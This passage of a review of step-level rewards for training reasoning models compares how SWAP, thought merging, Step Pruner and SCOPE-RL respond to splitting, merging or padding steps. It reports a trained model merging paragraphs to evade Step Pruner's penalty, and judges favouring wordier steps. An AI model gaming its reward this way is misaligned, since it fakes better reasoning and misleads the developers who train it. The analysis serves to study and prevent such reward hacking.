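| SWAP | 46.5 | 4,367 |

Progress rewards account for most of the gain in accuracy. Directing the penalty at the least useful steps mainly saves tokens. On the larger Qwen3-14B, SWAP reached 77.6% and plain GRPO 77.4%, but SWAP used 4,324 tokens per answer, compared with 6,975 for GRPO. The version without a length penalty also shortened answers, which would be expected from the subtraction if the average reward was positive. But plain GRPO shortened them too, so this is weak evidence that the subtraction had that effect.

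The team tested its progress measure by deleting steps from correct solutions and having the model complete them again. Deleting a high-scoring step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, a random step by 5.5 and a low-scoring step by 1.3. The measure therefore identifies useful steps fairly well, though the test doesn't show how training responds to a rearranged chain.

SWAP may handle early guesses poorly. If a chain states the right answer before deriving it, the probability jumps at once and the derivation receives little reward. In an overlong answer, the derivation would also take most of the penalty. SWAP needs a known answer to compute these rewards and penalties, and the team treats open-ended tasks without one as out of scope.

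### Rewarding a run of steps once

He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, reward runs of steps instead of single steps. A judge model marks each step, a program merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one "thought", and each thought gets a single reward. The team presents this as a guard against models repeating whatever pattern earns a positive score.

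In a correct solution, each correct thought earns $+r$ and each incorrect one $-r$, except that the last thought receives the outcome advantage $a$ instead. The value of $r$ is proportional to the share of answers in the group that are correct. Since correct and incorrect thoughts alternate, their rewards cancel when the program adds them up to the end:

$$A = \begin{cases} a & \text{for tokens in correct thoughts} \\ a - r & \text{for tokens in incorrect thoughts} \end{cases}$$

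Suppose a solution has three correct steps, one wrong step and two more correct steps, with $a = 1$ and $r = 0.2$. If each step earned its own reward, the first step's advantage would be 1.6. Splitting each of the first three steps in two would raise it to 2.2. When steps are merged by verdict, the first step's advantage is 1.0 in both cases, and the wrong step's is 0.8.

Correct filler is grouped with the thought around it, so its tokens get the same advantage as they would under an outcome reward. Merging steps in the text is riskier, because the model avoids the penalty for a wrong step if it writes that step and a correct neighbour as one and the judge passes the combined step.

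For wrong solutions, the judge instead compares the reasoning with the written answer that follows it. Steps that reappear in the answer keep the full penalty, and the others get an advantage of zero. A model can therefore add unrelated exploration to a wrong solution without a penalty on those tokens.

The cancellation also depends on the final verdict. If the judge wrongly marks the last thought of a correct solution as incorrect, the rewards no longer alternate as intended, and every earlier token gains an extra $r$.

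On DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.1% to 50.1% with 700 training problems. GRPO with outcome rewards reached 49.6% with 4,250 problems. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.3% under GRPO. The method involved more work than training on 700 problems, because the team sampled further solutions and discarded those that received no step-level reward.

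Replacing the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a weaker 4-billion-parameter one lowered the smaller trained model's average over four benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 51.3%. The method still needs known answers to separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

These results don't isolate the benefit of merging. In the main ablations, He and colleagues removed the rewards for correct solutions or those for wrong solutions, but kept the merging. They also tracked accuracy, not the number of steps or thoughts.

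### Charging for extra paragraphs

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, put a price on steps. Their method, Step Pruner, treats each paragraph as a step and looks for the correct answer with the fewest paragraphs in a group of four. If that answer has $S^*$ paragraphs, an answer with $S$ paragraphs earns

$$R = \text{correct} - \beta \max(0,\ S - S^*)$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and $\beta$ is usually 0.01. A wrong answer gains nothing by being shorter than $S^*$, and the program skips problems on which all four answers are wrong.

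Splitting a paragraph or adding a new paragraph of filler increases the penalty, but adding filler to an existing paragraph does not. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to remove blank lines. A correct answer with 20 paragraphs scores 0.92 if another correct answer has 12, but rewriting it as 12 longer paragraphs raises its score to 1 without removing any reasoning.

This incentive can be large even though $\beta$ is small. Suppose all four answers are correct, one with 12 paragraphs and three with 20. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the shorter answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. An answer checker would give the same advantages if one answer were right and three were wrong. They would also be the same with $\beta = 0.001$, because the division cancels $\beta$ when every answer is correct. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues found similar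 final lengths for values of $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.01.

The model did merge paragraphs during training. The team published curves for paragraph count, paragraph length and total tokens. At first, paragraphs became fewer and only slightly longer, so the answers shrank. Later, the paragraphs lengthened faster and the total length stopped falling. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model started merging early, and its final answers were longer than with smaller values of $\beta$.

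In response, the team stopped training once the total number of tokens stopped falling. This limits the exploit but leaves the incentive in the reward. Paragraphs were already growing before then, and the team acknowledges that the method may produce overly long paragraphs that are harder to read.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model. Each cell gives accuracy, then tokens per answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

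| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Step Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.8%; 4,053 | 93.0%; 3,009 | 92.0%; 1,353 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3%; 14,839 | 53.3%; 9,222 | 50.0%; 4,502 |
| GSM8K | 85.6%; 508 | 88.8%; 919 | 89.0%; 344 |
| GPQA | 52.0%; 8,195 | 50.0%; 6,456 | 51.5%; 3,925 |

The answers became much shorter with little change in accuracy. The drop on AIME is one problem out of 30. Step Pruner thus seems to have removed a good deal of text as well as line breaks, at least before the team stopped training.

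A penalty on tokens did far more damage, reducing MATH-500 answers to 598 tokens and accuracy to 64.2%. One plausible reason is that a model can avoid a paragraph penalty by merging paragraphs, but can avoid a token penalty only by writing less. But the token penalty was also stronger. Under the reported weights, ten extra tokens were penalized as much as one extra paragraph, and most paragraphs are longer than ten tokens.

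The evidence that paragraphs approximate steps is also limited. Google's Gemini 2.5 counted the steps in 2,000 answers, and its counts had a correlation of 0.661 with the number of paragraphs. Gemini was told how paragraphs were separated and asked to count even short ones, which probably raised the correlation. All the answers came from the model before training, and the relation may weaken once the model learns to merge paragraphs.

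### Multiplying bounded scores

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, train a model in two stages. The second stage gives a wrong answer zero and scores a correct one by multiplying three terms:

$$Q = S_u \times \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\ln(N+1)}$$

A judge model splits the reasoning into $N$ steps and labels each one as useful, mechanical, redundant, an error, or a needless retreat from correct work. $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, and $r_k$ is the share with each other label $k$. The weights $\lambda_k$ run from 0.05 for mechanical steps to 0.40 for errors. The last term falls slowly as the number of steps grows.

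Every term is at most 1, so the reward, unlike a sum, cannot grow without limit. But it can still depend on how the judge divides the text into steps. The table starts with an invented solution of six useful steps, three mechanical ones and one redundant one.

| Change | Useful share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.263 |
| Each useful step becomes two useful steps | 0.75 | 0.304 |
| The three mechanical steps become one | 0.75 | 0.346 |
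| Two restatements added, both marked redundant | 0.50 | 0.206 |
| Two restatements added, both marked useful | 0.67 | 0.284 |

Padding lowers the reward if the judge recognises it as padding. Splitting useful steps or merging mechanical ones raises the reward, because either change increases the share of useful steps. When every step is useful, merging raises the reward through the last term, from 0.455 for ten steps to 0.743 for one.

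Line breaks alone should not produce these effects, because the judge has to identify individual reasoning actions regardless of layout, but it is uncertain how reliably it does this. In a check of 1,250 steps, a judge agreed with human experts about which steps were useful almost as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.75 compared with 0.79). However, a model had already divided the reasoning into steps before the experts saw it, and the judge was the Gemini model used for evaluation, not the GPT-4.1-mini model that supplied the training rewards.

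The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B on four mathematics and science benchmarks after training on one of the two problem sets.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Useful steps (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.80 | 56.79 | 6,936 |
| First stage only | 65.86 | 60.73 | 6,948 |
| Both stages | 66.35 | 64.52 | 5,815 |
| Both stages, without $S_u$ | 58.81 | 58.84 | 4,281 |
| Both stages, without the step-count term | 63.33 | 62.37 | 7,882 |

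Most of the gain in accuracy came before the model received the multiplied reward. In the first stage, the program gave it hard problems as a series of sub-questions with known answers. The model earned credit for the sub-answers it got right before its first mistake, and further credit if it then solved the main problem. Another model had fixed the number of sub-questions in advance, so the model in training could not earn more by writing more steps.

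The second stage mainly shortened the answers and raised the useful share. Without $S_u$, the reward consists only of penalties, which are smaller for cleaner and shorter chains. The model trained this way wrote short answers that were less accurate. Removing the step-count term instead made answers longer than after the first stage.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many steps the trained models wrote, so the higher share of useful steps could partly reflect different step boundaries. Human preferences suggest that at least some of the improvement was real. Three experts compared 200 pairs of correct answers, and in 69% of pairs a majority found the fully trained model's answer less redundant than the GRPO model's. That comparison covers both training stages together.

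### When the scorer is biased

A reward with sound arithmetic can still favour padding if its inputs are biased. The last two rows of the SCOPE-RL example use the same formula, and whether the restatements lower or raise the reward depends only on the judge's labels. A learned progress verifier could cause the same problem. If its estimate rose by 0.02 after each filler line, ten such lines would earn 0.2 even though the true chance of success had not changed. *CoLD* found this kind of bias in its experiments, where a PRM gave wordier steps higher scores.

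Merging by verdict limits some of this damage, because a run of favourable verdicts earns no more than a single one, but it cannot correct a judge that passes wrong steps. Step Pruner uses no learned scores, but its paragraph count can be misleading in other ways.

None of the main experiments in the five papers split, merged or padded finished chains to see how the reward changed. The deletion test for SWAP came closest. The table gives the effects implied by the formulas, assuming the verdicts on unedited text stay the same. It also gives the length measurements from the main results.

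| Method | Splitting | Merging | Padding | Length measured in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress under a prover | Weakens credit and blame per token | Strengthens credit and blame per token | Earns no progress reward | None |
| SWAP | Almost no effect from line breaks | Almost no effect from line breaks | Earns no progress reward and may bring a penalty | Tokens |
| Thought merging | No effect if both parts keep the verdict | Can hide an error | No extra credit per token in correct solutions | None |
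| Step Pruner | Costs reward above the minimum | Pays | Costs reward as a new paragraph, free inside one | Paragraphs and tokens |
| SCOPE-RL, second stage | Pays if both parts count as useful | Pays for mechanical steps, or when all steps are useful | Costs reward unless the judge marks it useful | Tokens |
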